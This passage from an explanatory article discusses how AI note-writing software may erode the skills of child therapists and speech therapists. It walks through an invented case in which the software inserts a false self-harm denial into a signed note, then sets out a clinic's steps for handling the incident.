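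None of these studies measured therapists. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* argues that interns who follow AI suggestions may never learn to examine a client properly, but it relies on the Polish study and on research with other groups, including people writing essays. Gavazzi (2026), in *The Illusion of Competence*, imagines a psychologist who at first consults AI after thinking a case through, but gradually starts consulting it beforehand. Her notes look as good as ever, so neither she nor her clients notice that her skill is declining. This is a plausible reason to measure skill directly, but it is an opinion and not evidence that the decline happens.

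Even if a therapist does better with the software than she ever did alone, she needs her unaided skill when the software is switched off, when a family refuses it and whenever she has to judge whether its output is wrong. Gavazzi recommends that psychologists form their own view of a case before consulting AI and keep writing their own notes, because writing makes them explain why they chose a treatment. Sánchez proposes regular tests of unaided performance but acknowledges that nobody knows how often to hold them or how large a change they could detect.

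For a speech therapist, a quick version would be to transcribe 20 words by hand from one child in ten before looking at the software's transcript. She should start doing this a few weeks before the product arrives so that she can compare later results with earlier ones. Regular hand transcription might preserve her skill, and the comparison would at least reveal a decline. A trainee should transcribe every child's words herself until her supervisor is satisfied.

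### Reporting an incident

Clinicians interviewed by Johnson and colleagues said that AI-written notes could add, omit or distort important details of a session. Such errors may already have legal consequences. According to an opinion article cited by Sánchez, the body that handles negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims that identify AI as a possible factor in a patient's care.

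In an invented but realistic case, a psychologist sees a 13-year-old girl about panic attacks and doesn't ask about self-harm. The software's draft note includes the sentence "She denied thoughts of self-harm", and the psychologist signs it at the end of a day with seven sessions. Two days later the psychologist is ill, and a colleague reads the note and postpones the girl's next appointment by two weeks. That afternoon the girl's father phones, worried. The colleague speaks to the girl, learns that she has been thinking of hurting herself and sees her the same day.

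The girl came to no harm, but only because her father phoned. The clinic should treat this as a serious incident and take these steps:

1. **Protect the child.** The colleague agrees a safety plan with the girl and her father, and tells them that the note was wrong.
2. **Keep the evidence.** The clinic saves the draft, the signed note, the editing log and the software's version number. If the session audio still exists, it pauses the automatic deletion and tells the family why.
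3. **Correct the record.** The psychologist adds a dated correction without erasing the original sentence, and the clinic informs anyone who received the note.
4. **Describe what happened before assigning blame.** The report states that the draft contained a denial the girl never made, that the psychologist approved it in 50 seconds and that she had no break that afternoon. "The clinician failed to check" would be true, but it would leave out the software and the timetable.
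5. **Look for other cases.** Staff search the last 200 notes and find the same kind of sentence in 30. The therapists confirm that in six of those sessions nobody had asked the question. Each of the six children needs a call that day.
6. **Tell the people who can fix it.** The supplier gets a description without the girl's identifying details. The clinic also checks whether device, privacy or licensing rules require a report to a regulator.
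7. **Apply the stopping rule.** The software may no longer write anything about risk, and therapists write that part of the note themselves.

The psychologist who signed the note should see the report before the clinic files it, because she may know something that isn't in the logs, such as a warning she had already sent about the same fault. The clinic should then include an invented denial in its next round of seeded test cases and count how many therapists catch it.
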